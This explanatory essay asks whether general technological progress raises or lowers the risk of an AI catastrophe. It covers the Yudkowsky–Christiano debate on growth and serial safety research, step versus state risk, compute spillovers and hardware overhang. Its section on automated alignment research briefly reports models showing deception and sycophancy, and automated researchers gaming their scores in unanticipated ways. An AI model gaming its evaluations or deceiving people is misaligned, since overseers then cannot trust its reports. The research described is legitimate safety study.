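# Does General Technological Progress Raise or Lower the Risk of an AI Catastrophe?

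## The question and the terms it is argued in

General technological progress means advances in science and technology, and growth in wealth, across the economy, excluding work on AI itself. An AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a comparably large and permanent loss, caused by AI systems or their use. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether general technological progress makes an AI catastrophe more or less likely.

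In a 2024 online forum post, *How bad would AI progress need to be for us to think ...*, Jim Buhler asked how harmful AI progress would have to be before people should consider technological progress as a whole harmful too. He started from two opinions common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of doing the most good. Its members widely believe that AI progress is acutely harmful because it adds to existential risk, the risk of extinction or of some equally lasting ruin. Buhler's example is the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called work on AI capabilities "the most destructive job per unit of effort that you could possibly have". The same people generally welcome economic growth, science and the rest of technology, as long as no catastrophe cuts the future short. But AI developers are part of the same economy, so whatever makes scientists more productive or investors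 richer helps them too.

Buhler's first reaction was that this help surely cannot outweigh the benefits to everybody else, and that nobody can ask billions of people to wait for better lives because a tiny minority is making AI less safe. But he also thought there must be some level of harm from AI beyond which slowing everything would be worth it (whether such a threshold has to exist is disputed). He then asked why people believe the world has not already passed that threshold.

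### Three questions about speed

People who argue about technological progress and AI risk often answer one question with reasons that belong to another. The narrowest question is whether AI development should speed up or slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Someone can favour that delay and still want faster vaccine development and cheaper electricity. Halting AI development also would not necessarily halt growth. A Semafor columnist found one plan for a pause of a couple of years politically far-fetched, but thought existing AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if work on frontier models stopped at once.

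A much broader question is whether everything should go faster, including AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), imagines a burst of progress that leaves science, the economy, culture and moral norms all one year ahead of where they would have been. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a version of the question in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). He compared worlds whose economies grow by 4% and by 1% a year, and asked which would be more likely to reach "friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe for humanity, before an unfriendly kind. He could not recall anyone in his field debating the matter before then.

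Buhler's puzzle concerns the case in between, where everything except AI speeds up. That case is hard to arrange, because a laboratory that designs better batteries or a university that trains better engineers has little control over who uses the results.

The word "progress" makes the three questions easier to confuse. Some people use it for any advance in tools and output, while others use it only for change that leaves people better off, which makes progress good by definition. The broad approval of technological progress also rests on a reasonable habit. A commenter on *The technology bucket error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that sufficient evidence can override, much as most people hold that lying is bad but allow exceptions. The narrow question about AI is whether it is such an exception, and answering yes would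 not settle whether progress in other technologies, such as batteries, is good.

### Levels, rates and two kinds of risk

A higher level of technology is different from a faster rate of change. A town with electric light in every house is at a higher level than a town with gas lamps, whether its wiring took five years or fifty. If the wiring took five years, many households meet their first faulty socket in the same winter, when there are few electricians. A generation after the work is finished, the town has the same sockets and the same fires at either speed. In this debate, acceleration means only that a society passes through the same sequence of technologies faster. It is "sector-neutral" when every technology speeds up equally.

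A similar distinction separates state risks from step risks. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference page of the Effective Altruism Forum, it appears to have originated with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide readership. A state risk lasts as long as a society stays in a dangerous condition. In a nuclear standoff, for example, each year brings another chance of a false alarm or a reckless leader. Forty years are therefore more dangerous than ten, other things equal, which is a reason to end the standoff early.

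Transition risk, or step risk, comes from taking a step. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. That danger came from the detonation itself, so waiting another year would not have increased it, and would have reduced it only if the physicists had used the year to check their calculations. Transition risks therefore create no general presumption in favor of going slowly or going fast.

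In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a study in growth economics, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) separate the danger of possessing a technology (state risk) from the danger of developing it (transition risk). Knowing how to make nuclear weapons creates state risk. Their examples of transition risk are a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. One invention can carry both risks. The first nuclear test posed a one-time danger, and the arsenals that followed created a continuing one. A society that stopped developing technology would face no transition risk, but its state risk would continue.

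The Forum's page calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. That label fits if the danger lies mostly in switching on the first system that people cannot control, but it fits less well if the danger comes from living for decades with powerful systems that any government or criminal group could misuse. Much of the disagreement about speed arises because people picture different versions of the catastrophe.

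### How progress reaches AI

Because people build AI, technological progress can bring forward both the day when dangerous systems exist and the day when people know how to control them or agree not to build them. Asteroid risk is different because progress cannot change when an asteroid would strike, though it can provide better telescopes and some means of deflection before then.

Ord sorts the possible ends of humanity by whether progress changes their date. It would not change the date of a supervolcano, an asteroid or the burning out of the sun. The date of a nuclear war or the premature exhaustion of resources would depend on how fast civilisation develops, and an AI catastrophe belongs to this second group. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by one year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which may be far higher. If the end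 also comes a year earlier, humanity loses a year. Ord does not try to say which kind of ending is likelier, but he complains that people who write about the value of progress rarely consider the question.

A spillover is a gain in one field that speeds work in another. For example, firms developed graphics chips to make video games look better, and AI researchers found that the same chips were good at training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Without spillovers, people could enrich the rest of the economy without advancing AI, and Buhler's puzzle would not arise. Spillovers can also help safety research, because researchers looking for flaws in a model can use cheaper chips to run their experiments.

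The "sanity waterline" is Yudkowsky's term for the general level of sound reasoning in a society, as opposed to the skill of its best thinkers. The waterline is low in a country that has a few brilliant epidemiologists but whose public cannot tell a medical trial from an advertisement. The term matters here because legislators, investors and voters will take part in decisions about AI, and few of them are specialists. Education and wealth might raise the waterline, so general progress could affect AI risk in a way that does not depend on better chips.

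Coordination is the ability of firms and states to agree on a course that none would take alone, and to keep to it. Boats fishing the same bay would all do better in the long run if each caught less, but a crew that holds back alone leaves more fish for the others. AI developers describe their own position similarly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a 2026 joint statement in his newsletter. Its supporters, who included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, warned that industry and governments may need the option to gain time if AI begins to automate AI research, and that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

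### Longtermists and the progress movement

Yudkowsky argues that faster growth leaves less time to make AI safe. Jason Crawford, founder of The Roots of Progress, thinks that more knowledge, infrastructure and wealth may be the best protection, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a related conclusion from growth models, provided governments regulate well. Others care less about overall speed than about which technologies come first. Bostrom named this approach differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also takes this approach. His *On progress and prosperity* (2014) starts from the usual argument that progress has brought large gains and so should continue to do so.

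Two movements have carried on much of this debate. Longtermists hold that the fate of people in the far future matters enormously, which makes extinction the worst outcome. Progress studies is a looser group of writers, founders and economists who want to know what caused the material progress of the last few centuries and how to get more of it. *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (Daniel, 2021) briefly compares the two from the longtermist side. Daniel called his comparison somewhat cartoonish, but Crawford, from the progress studies side, thought it was a good characterisation.

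According to Daniel, progress advocates and longtermists mostly agree about the past. Both regard the Industrial Revolution as an immense gain for human well-being that most people undervalue. Longtermists would also count the Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb as a turning point, because they first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. Looking ahead, progress advocates fear stagnation because science seems to be slowing, ideas are getting harder to find, and growth may be ending. Longtermists agree that permanent stagnation would be a disaster, but they worry more about engineered pandemics and AI systems with the wrong aims.

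In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* ("XR" is existential risk), posted within days of Daniel's piece, Crawford compared humanity to passengers in a car on a highway. Both camps think the trip is good and that going faster would be better if the car does not crash. Longtermists believe the driver needs a firmer grip on the wheel before accelerating. Progress advocates believe the car is already losing speed, and for them better steering comes second to regaining it. Crawford's own view was that technology is good by default, with specific dangers to watch for and an occasional short moratorium in a single field. He suspected the other camp of reversing the burden of proof.

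Part of the disagreement is about how long civilisation will last. Crawford objected to longtermists who ask what difference a few hundred years' head start could make to a civilisation that survives for millions. He said the growth rate mattered, not a fixed number of years. Daniel replied that over 500 years, growth of 3% a year instead of 2% gives about 21 doublings of output instead of 14, a difference of roughly a hundredfold. That is a very large gain if civilisation ends after those 500 years. But physical limits must stop exponential growth within thousands of years, if not hundreds, and in a future of billions of years today's growth rate only affects how soon output reaches its plateau. A small change in the chance of reaching that plateau then matters more. The economist Tyler Cowen, a leading figure in progress studies, once guessed, half seriously, that humanity has 700 or 800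 years left, and growth matters much more if humanity has only that long. Crawford does not share the guess. He hopes for billions of years and still doubts that slowing down would reduce the risk.

In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Crawford and the magazine's editor, Clara Collier, came closer to the source of the disagreement. Crawford thinks effective altruists treat progress as a nearly unstoppable force that they might at best delay by a decade or two. He thinks it is fragile, because most inventive periods in history soon died out. He also distrusts attempts to put a probability on AI doom when so much is unknown. Collier is an effective altruist but not a longtermist, and she shares some of his doubts about such numbers. But she does not think the question is unknowable, because the arguments for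 AI risk mostly concern existing technologies and what they might do within years or decades.

Crawford and Collier held similar views on steering technology. Crawford rejected the idea that progress can only be sped up or slowed down as a whole, and he favours testing AI models before release. But he sees a lack of detailed work on how to tell in advance which technologies will do more harm than good, and without it he expects the wish to steer to turn into general calls for a halt. Earlier in the exchange, he had charged that effective altruists always worry about what new technology could do wrong. Collier replied that those worries mostly concern AI and gene synthesis, and that some of the more promising ways to reduce the risks, such as computer security and protective equipment, need more technology.

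Ord's argument doesn't fit neatly into either camp. He calls himself an advocate for progress, and he doesn't dispute that progress is better than stasis and may need protecting if it is fragile, but he has doubts about speeding it up. In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a Progress Forum reader asked whether anyone had a good reply to those doubts, and the answer was a link to Aschenbrenner's work on growth and risk.

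## The case that faster growth leaves less time to make AI safe

Yudkowsky grew up thinking of economic growth as perhaps the main thing that separates life in the twenty-first century from life in the Middle Ages. He still thought "economic growth is good" was an excellent first approximation for a world that carries on by steady technological progress, but he had doubts about it for a world whose future depends on which kind of AI people build first.

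### The argument, step by step

He assumes that the outcome essentially comes down to a race between safe and unsafe AI. If so, growth matters to the long-run future mainly because it affects which one wins.

In 2013 he thought a safe AI would require a theory of how a system that keeps rewriting itself can hold on to its original goals, and a way of giving it the right goals to begin with. He expected this research to be mathematical and to have great serial depth, meaning that many of its insights would have to build on earlier ones, so extra people could not shorten it much. He believed an unsafe AI would be easier to build, because its builders could cobble it together from many pieces. A commenter called knb explained that someone who wants to be sure a system will keep its values has to know how the whole of it works, whereas a tangle of parts with enough processing power may run without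 anyone understanding it.

Unsafe AI research gains more from extra researchers than safety research does, and Yudkowsky thought it probably gains more from extra computing power too. A richer world gives both kinds of research more people, money and machines, but AI developers can use these to finish sooner and safety researchers mostly can't. Growth therefore brings forward the arrival of unsafe AI by more than it speeds up the work of making AI safe. Yudkowsky wrote that higher growth roughly "speeds up time", and that he would prefer unsafe AI to arrive by default in 2055 rather than 2035.

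The argument depends on a slower economy affecting the two kinds of work differently. Another commenter, mwengler, pointed out that if it slows both in the same proportion, it only delays the result without changing which finishes first.

Faster growth could leave too little time for safety work if extra resources speed up AI development but not safety research. Suppose that making AI safe takes ten research steps of two years each, and that each step needs the result of the one before. The safety work then takes twenty years, however many people join. Suppose also that building the AI would take thirty years with today's resources and half as long with twice the resources. The safety researchers would finish ten years early with today's resources, but with twice the resources the AI would arrive in year 15, when they were halfway through their eighth step.

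Gradual growth works the same way. Suppose the AI project needs thirty years' worth of resources at today's budget, and that budget grows with the economy. At the two growth rates Yudkowsky compared, 1% and 4% a year, the project takes about 26 years and slightly less than 20 years respectively. The safety researchers, who need 20 years, finish six years early in the slow economy and slightly too late in the fast one. But the growth rate changes the outcome only if the project needs between roughly 22 and 30 years' worth of resources. If it needed fifteen, the researchers would be too late at either growth rate, and if it needed sixty, they would be in time at either.

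Yudkowsky anticipated some objections. Growth gives altruists more money for safety research, but it also gives the rest of the AI field more money. It might produce more geniuses, or bring forward technologies that make people more intelligent, but more geniuses would also work on unsafe AI, which would arrive sooner. He thought people could invent any number of spurious arguments for growth by picking out one good effect and forgetting the shorter deadline.

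He asked whether a good person should avoid chances to speed up the world economy. He did not propose that anyone try to slow it, which he thought risky and unlikely to achieve much. He had been thinking of collecting his ideas for raising growth, such as a network of self-driving electric cars, into a post, but felt inhibited about promoting things that would leave everyone worse off if they succeeded.

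### A version without serial depth

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He supposed that unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and that people currently do 10 units a year on unsafe AI and 1 unit a year on safe AI. If the economy never grows, the world has 100 years to change course before unsafe AI arrives. If the economy and both kinds of research grow by 5% a year, it has about 35 years.

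In Dai's example, safety researchers complete 100 units of work before the deadline in either economy, so growth does not put them any further behind. But the faster economy reaches the deadline 65 years sooner, which leaves less time for something else to change, such as how people divide their effort between the two kinds of research. Dai allowed that growth might make such a change more likely in any given year, but he doubted that the increase would be enough to make up for the lost years.

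Yudkowsky added that many of the likely reasons for such a change centred on the effective altruism movement and the rationalist community around it, which were growing faster than the economy. If a movement doubles every few years for reasons unrelated to economic growth, each extra year before advanced AI arrives is very valuable. The commenter owencb considered this the strongest single argument that growth might currently be bad. But he said its strength depends on how much faster the movement would grow in a richer economy, and he didn't know how anyone could measure that. He guessed that a richer economy would speed up the movement's growth somewhat, but probably less than proportionally.

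### Is the argument too long a chain?

In the thread under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano objected that the argument requires five claims to all be true. He saw no way to defend giving any of them a probability above one half, and he put the chance that all five hold below 1%. (Five independent claims at exactly one half would give about 3%.) He thought the effect would be tiny even if all five were true. On his rough figures, one year of 1% higher productivity would then make the future 0.002% worse, or 0.00002% after multiplying by a 1% chance that the claims are all true. He guessed that a lower risk of war alone would be worth several orders of magnitude more.

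Yudkowsky replied that readers who have learned to distrust long conjunctions can fall into an opposite error, which he called the "unpacking fallacy". Almost any event looks improbable once someone describes a single path to it as a series of requirements. Before 1969, a sceptic could have listed many supposed requirements for a moon landing, some of which would have turned out to be unnecessary, and left out every alternative route. He also complained that people break a claim down this way without doing the same to its negation, which might look even less probable. He then went through Christiano's list and gave his own odds.

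| Christiano's claim | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Whether people get safe or unsafe AI matters more than anything else for future welfare | 5:1 to 10:1 in favour |
| This will happen quite soon, and relevant work has begun | Not relevant; even 80 years would not reassure him |
| Safety depends mainly on having a theory of stable goals | Taken together with the next claim |
| The main difficulty in finding that theory, compared with building unsafe AI, is serial depth | 2:1 to 4:1 in favour, for the two claims together |
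| A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably affects how parallel AI work is | Not independent of the first claim; 10:1 or better |

Multiplied together, Yudkowsky's odds imply a probability between about one half and two thirds, at least fifty times Christiano's figure.

Psychological research didn't settle the matter. A commenter, ChrisHallquist, spent a few hours on it and reported that people do give different answers when a question spells out its parts. In a 1994 paper by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, for example, people thought a death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" more probable than a death from "natural causes", and Stanford physicians made the same kind of mistake about a patient. But these experiments mostly used lists of alternatives, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about lists of requirements. Nick Beckstead added that the results show that people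 are inconsistent, but not which way of asking is better.

Christiano denied committing a fallacy. He argued that Yudkowsky had described one specific route by which growth could do harm, and that there are many alternatives, which don't form a chain of their own. Most events that happened were improbable beforehand, he said, just as the winning lottery number was. He also thought Yudkowsky had chosen one model of AI research from a wide range. There might instead be two approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well and the other badly, and then serial depth would not matter. Or suppose a dam is safe only if its engineers understand it before they build it. It would be odd to conclude that hiring more engineers makes the dam less safe because one of them might stumble on a crude way to build it.

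The dam comparison is weaker than it looks, because the engineers all work for one client who can wait for their report. AI developers compete with each other, and one that happens to find a crude method may well use it. Christiano's broader point about the range of models is harder to answer, because Yudkowsky's odds of 2:1 to 4:1 depend on his view of the safety problem, and a reader who doesn't share that view has no reason to adopt them.

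Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano comes from the first claim in the table. Yudkowsky took seriously the possibility of a "local" intelligence explosion, in which one project's AI improves itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Little else about the economy would matter in that case, and he asked whether Christiano's case for growth rested simply on doubting that such an explosion would happen. Christiano gave it a small probability, but he thought growth would help even then, partly because better-educated people would handle the situation better.

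Yudkowsky could not see how faster growth would produce those better decisions. He asked readers to imagine that the world had made the progress of 1913 to 2013 in ten fewer years, reaching the 2013 level of development in 2003. Its people would be no richer than the people of 2013 and would have had ten fewer years to think. He admitted that this comparison is much subtler than asking whether a poorer world would be wiser. He considered the main weakness of his argument to be that growth has many other effects, whose combined benefit might outweigh the harm of having less time.

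### Does growth make research more parallel?

Katja Grace, who also writes about AI risk, found a more basic problem. She granted for the sake of argument that safety research gains less than other AI research from adding people, but she denied that growth adds people. If the population stays about the same, a more productive economy lets each person do more in a lifetime, so one researcher can do in sequence what several would otherwise have shared. For example, a self-driving car lets a mathematician work during the hours she used to spend driving. On this view, growth has the same effect as each researcher working for longer before a beginner replaces her, which should favour research that depends on long chains of thought.

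When another commenter quoted Grace's point in the thread, Yudkowsky doubted that Christiano would agree with it, but he did. Christiano wrote that growth leaves about the same number of people working at any one time, so it is roughly neutral for work that has to be spread out over time. But each person completes a larger share of the project, which helps if the hard part is passing half-formed ideas between people. Yudkowsky would be right about the direction of the effect only if safety research suffered several times more from being compressed in time than from being divided among people. Christiano still thought the effect was tiny.

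If Grace is right, growth would shorten the two-year steps in the invented example. When resources double, the AI arrives in year 15, so the safety researchers keep up if each step shrinks to a year and a half, a cut of a quarter compared with a cut of half in the AI project's duration. Whether growth would shorten the steps that much depends on what they involve. Better tools and fewer errands speed up calculation, but they do much less to shorten the wait for someone to have a new idea or for researchers to notice that their field's favourite approach has failed. Grace also assumes that the number of AI researchers stays roughly constant, but growth could increase it by making AI more profitable and drawing people in from other work. Christiano acknowledged this effect but thought it was small.

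### Small fields and large ones

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued that growth might help safety research more than other research because the safety field was so small. Rob Bensinger thought that a little extra money, influence or talent for safety should matter much more than a fairly large change in the rest of AI research. A commenter called jimrandomh argued that computer chip research already had all the money it could use, so more would hardly speed it up, while safety research could still gain from adding people. Yudkowsky replied that his argument would hold even if growth didn't change how fast chips improved, because unsafe AI depends mostly on the total work people put into it.

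Owencb doubted that the line between serial and parallel work is so firm, since institutions such as peer review help mathematicians explore new areas quickly by building on each other's results. He also expected richer societies to spend proportionally more on work that is a luxury in the short term, such as safety research, whereas ordinary AI research can often find funding because it is profitable. Finally, he suspected that Yudkowsky was picturing the safety researchers of 2013 doing much of all the safety work that would ever be done. If people who have not yet joined the field will do most of it, how fast the field grows matters more than how many hours its founders have.

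A commenter called Vaniver suggested that people overestimate how serial their own research is and how parallel other people's is. As a test, he asked Yudkowsky whether he would prefer two copies of himself working for six months or one working for a year, and then how he would answer for a researcher in another field. The test can't show that Yudkowsky was wrong about safety research, but this bias may have affected his judgment, because he was comparing a field he worked in with one he mostly watched from outside.

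A very small field can also look more serial than it is. A few researchers must take up even unrelated problems one after another, but more money would let others work on them at the same time. In the example, the safety work takes twenty years only if each of the ten steps depends on the one before. When a reader asked how safety research could become more parallel, Yudkowsky described a secret government project with thousands of researchers, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The project would keep them from leaking results that others could use to build unsafe AI. He warned that this might not solve the problem of steps that have to be done in order, and he considered it politically impossible.

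Yudkowsky confirmed to a reader that the 2013 debate had led him to question the conclusion, though not yet to reject it. Dai also said that he should perhaps be less sure. Yudkowsky does not seem to have published a fuller version of the argument or a retraction since. In 2020, a reader who remembered him making the claim about parallel work several times could not find an article on it, and another user pointed to the 2013 post.

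### Safety research by machine

In 2013 nobody could test whether safety research benefits from more labor and computing power. By 2026 AI systems were doing some of that research themselves. Because many copies can run at once, they are a very clear example of added labor.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had such systems try to repair ten known faults in AI models. ("Alignment" means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend.) The faults included deception, flattery of the user, and "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules. The automated researchers proposed training methods and training data, and tried to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once without damaging its general abilities. They reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the systems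 had not optimised for, in simulated conversations over many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had worked on.

Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same tests, and the best automated methods beat theirs. Anthropic, the AI company where part of the team works, reports that on deception the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap and the humans closed 20%. Giving the automated researchers the humans' ideas to start from did not improve the results. The team took this as a sign that current systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers on problems of this kind.

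The contest was uneven because the automated researchers could test a method, look at the score and try again, while the humans had to submit a method in one shot. Much of the difference may therefore reflect the number of attempts more than the quality of the ideas. That hardly matters for Yudkowsky's argument, and may even be the most interesting result, because it means that on these problems researchers can use computing power to improve safety by making more attempts, an advantage he thought belonged mainly to unsafe AI.

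The team chose faults that public tests could already measure, and it acknowledged that it is hard to measure whether automation speeds up progress toward aligned AI in general. A version of the study with a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops the word "reliably" and says the models' general abilities were "largely" preserved. It concludes only that automating this sort of work may be practical in the near term.

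Other experiments from the same company fit this pattern. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an automated agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak with very little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether safety research can keep up now that AI models are helping to develop their successors. The company's researchers also had automated systems work on "weak-to-strong supervision", which means using a weaker model to train a stronger one, much as people may someday have to train systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic concluded that automated research is already practical where a score can show whether a result is good. It also found that the systems sometimes gamed the score in ways nobody had anticipated, and that the main difficulty was shifting from having and testing ideas to designing the right measurements.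 All of these results come from people working at or with a company that sells the kind of system they tested, so outside replication would be useful.

The theory that Yudkowsky thought necessary is a different kind of problem, because nobody has a test that shows whether a system will keep its goals after rewriting itself many times, or whether people gave it the right goals. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) deals with work of this sort, where the task is vague and even experts have trouble checking the answer. It argues that even an AI that is not trying to sabotage the research could produce a convincing safety assessment with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, and that developers would then go ahead in the false belief that they had succeeded.

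In the plan that the paper examines, each generation of AI helps people align the next, so the work on one generation has to be sound before anyone can rely on it for the following one. Running a thousand copies of the current generation might shorten each step, but the steps would still have to happen in order. If all the copies share a blind spot, their agreement is only weak evidence that the work is sound.

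In the invented example, suppose automation cuts a safety step from two years to two months whenever the results can be clearly scored. With doubled resources, the AI arrives in year 15, and the safety researchers now finish first if at least three of their ten steps can be scored this way. But automation also speeds up AI development, and if the AI arrives in year 10 instead, they need at least six such steps. None of the 2026 experiments measured how much of the remaining safety problem can be clearly scored, or whether automation speeds up safety work more than it speeds up the rest of AI research.

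## How progress outside AI can make AI more capable and more dangerous

Progress outside AI can raise the risk by making AI more capable or by making the world easier to harm. Yudkowsky argues that growth helps AI developers by giving them more people, money and machines. A cheaper machine for making DNA wouldn't improve an AI model, but it would give a hostile or misused model another way to do damage. Other advances can reduce the risk by making the world harder to harm.

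### What other industries supply

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs to AI progress: compute (the hardware, software and infrastructure for running calculations), better algorithms, and data. AI researchers produce most of the algorithms, but they depend on chip factories, memory makers, power companies and investors for compute, and on nearly everyone who writes, films or measures things for data.

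Robotics could give AI more data to learn from. Science depends on observation, and Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, suggests that robots could collect observations faster and on a larger scale than people can. That would ease one of the limits on what even a very intelligent machine could discover. The contribution of brain science is more speculative. A commenter on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, a forum post about pausing AI, expected researchers to understand the brain's learning algorithm by 2030 and then try to run it on computers. The commenter gave little support for that date, but added, more plausibly, that asking people not to study the brain would not prevent this.

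The best-known spillover is the graphics chip. To draw a moving scene, a computer has to do the same simple arithmetic for millions of points on a screen, many times a second, so manufacturers designed chips that do many small calculations at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple multiplications and additions that a chip can do at the same time. Neural networks were an old idea that most AI researchers had neglected for decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, attributes this partly to herding around more popular ideas and says that inadequate hardware also held the technology back. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two graphics cards made for gamers to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that changed many researchers'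 minds.

Gamers continued to buy most graphics chips for another decade. According to the essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were making close to 100 million of them a year, mostly for video games, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI developers could therefore use an industry that had grown by selling to other customers.

Since then, AI's demand for computing power has outgrown what those customers would have paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated, says Google AI Studio lead* describes a leaked slide, shown to a team at Google, which said that the company's AI compute must double every six months and grow a thousandfold in four to five years. The Taiwanese company TSMC,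 which makes 90% to 95% of the world's most advanced chips, already seemed to be near full capacity, and the head of Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, publicly urged it to hurry. Memory chips were also scarce.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes a large technology company that expected supply to stay tight in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta kept building what seemed like an aggressive amount of computing infrastructure and then wanting more. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that chips, not power, were in short supply. His remark deserves some weight because he was admitting that his own industry was the bottleneck. If he was right, cheaper electricity would have helped AI less in the short run than another chip factory. Electricity would matter more once the factories caught up with demand, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a more reliable grid to help with both training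 and running AI.

### Other technologies as means of harm and of defence

Nielsen, a scientist, came to doubt whether he should work on science at all. He worries that a deeper understanding of nature leads to more powerful technologies, which let ordinary people and small groups do more good and more damage. He asks whether people will one day discover a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple, cheap instructions that someone with a typical education and resources could follow to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. He believes people will probably find one eventually if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner. He admits that this is partly an intuition from his training, and that many economists don't share it.

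Nielsen thinks the power an AI system confers matters more than who controls it. A perfectly obedient system could do terrible harm if it worked for a doomsday cult. That power depends partly on what other industries have built, because an AI that knows how to cause harm still needs the means. Cheaper biological synthesis makes it easier to turn a harmful design into a living organism. Autonomous weapons let software use force without soldiers who might refuse an order. One break-in can do far more damage in a country that runs its power grid, banks and supply chains over connected networks than in one that runs them by hand. Most of the people who developed these technologies wanted cures, security or convenience.

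These dangers also exist without AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds up Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other non-AI hazards from future technologies and gets a risk of about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. Both figures rest on one philosopher's judgements, and they are hard to separate because a pandemic engineered with an AI's help could count towards either.

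Other technologies make the same attack less harmful. Nielsen points out that a pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to an immune one, and that the danger of long-range missiles depends on whether an effective shield already exists. A surveillance system that detects an unusual outbreak within days gives a health service time to isolate patients, and faster vaccine development shortens the period when everyone else is vulnerable. Both work whether the outbreak came from an AI, a person or nature. In computing, Narayanan and Kapoor report that engineers now check AI-written code with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof can't catch mistakes in the specification, but it rules out whole classes of error that an attacker could exploit. Nielsen doubts that defence is always possible, and thinks the only protection against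 some discoveries might be to avoid the research that leads to them.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think society will have decades to adapt to AI. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products and from the spread of those products through the economy, and they expect the spread to be slow however quickly the methods improve. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and workflow and retrained their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not let the cars learn from crashes the way a chess program learns from lost games.

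In medicine, one company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Failures like this make organisations cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The survey predates systems that can carry out long tasks alone.

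Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's dangers and benefits come from deploying it, so faster progress in AI methods would not by itself bring disaster closer. People would have time to watch how a system behaves in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, and could build what the two call resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. If they are right, the supply of better chips matters much less to AI risk than Yudkowsky's argument implies.

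Slow adoption doesn't hold back attackers, however, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* A criminal can use a new tool without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse relies instead on the balance between attack and defence. They recall that in the internet's early years, worms caused billions of dollars of damage and fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites. Companies responded with safer browsers and operating systems, faster repairs, and rewards for people who reported flaws. Anyone, including attackers, could download automatic tools for finding flaws, but defenders benefited more because they had fuller access to their own systems.

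To prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the obstacles that remain after an attacker has learned how to carry one out. The attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments and companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

They don't expect the transition to be smooth. AI could give attackers the advantage for a while, and schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They also say that models anyone can download are at most a few months behind the best ones. A hospital that takes years to replace its computers will also take years to install better-protected ones, so the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor find reassuring also delays the defences they recommend. General progress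 helps here only if hospitals and power companies adopt its results before an attack.

*AI as Normal Technology* leaves out military AI, so its examples of cautious hospitals and carmakers are weak evidence of how fast armies will adopt autonomous weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect defences against human attackers to work against a misaligned AI, because they doubt that AI will become much more capable than people assisted by AI. Someone who expects a superintelligent system would not assume that these defences could stop it.

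### Hardware overhang

If progress in other fields supplies AI's inputs, holding back AI alone lets unused inputs pile up. One example is a hardware overhang, in which more computing power is available than existing AI systems use. Suppose governments ban new AI research for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train much larger systems, and AI might jump to roughly where it would have been without the ban, leaving safety researchers little time to study the stages in between.

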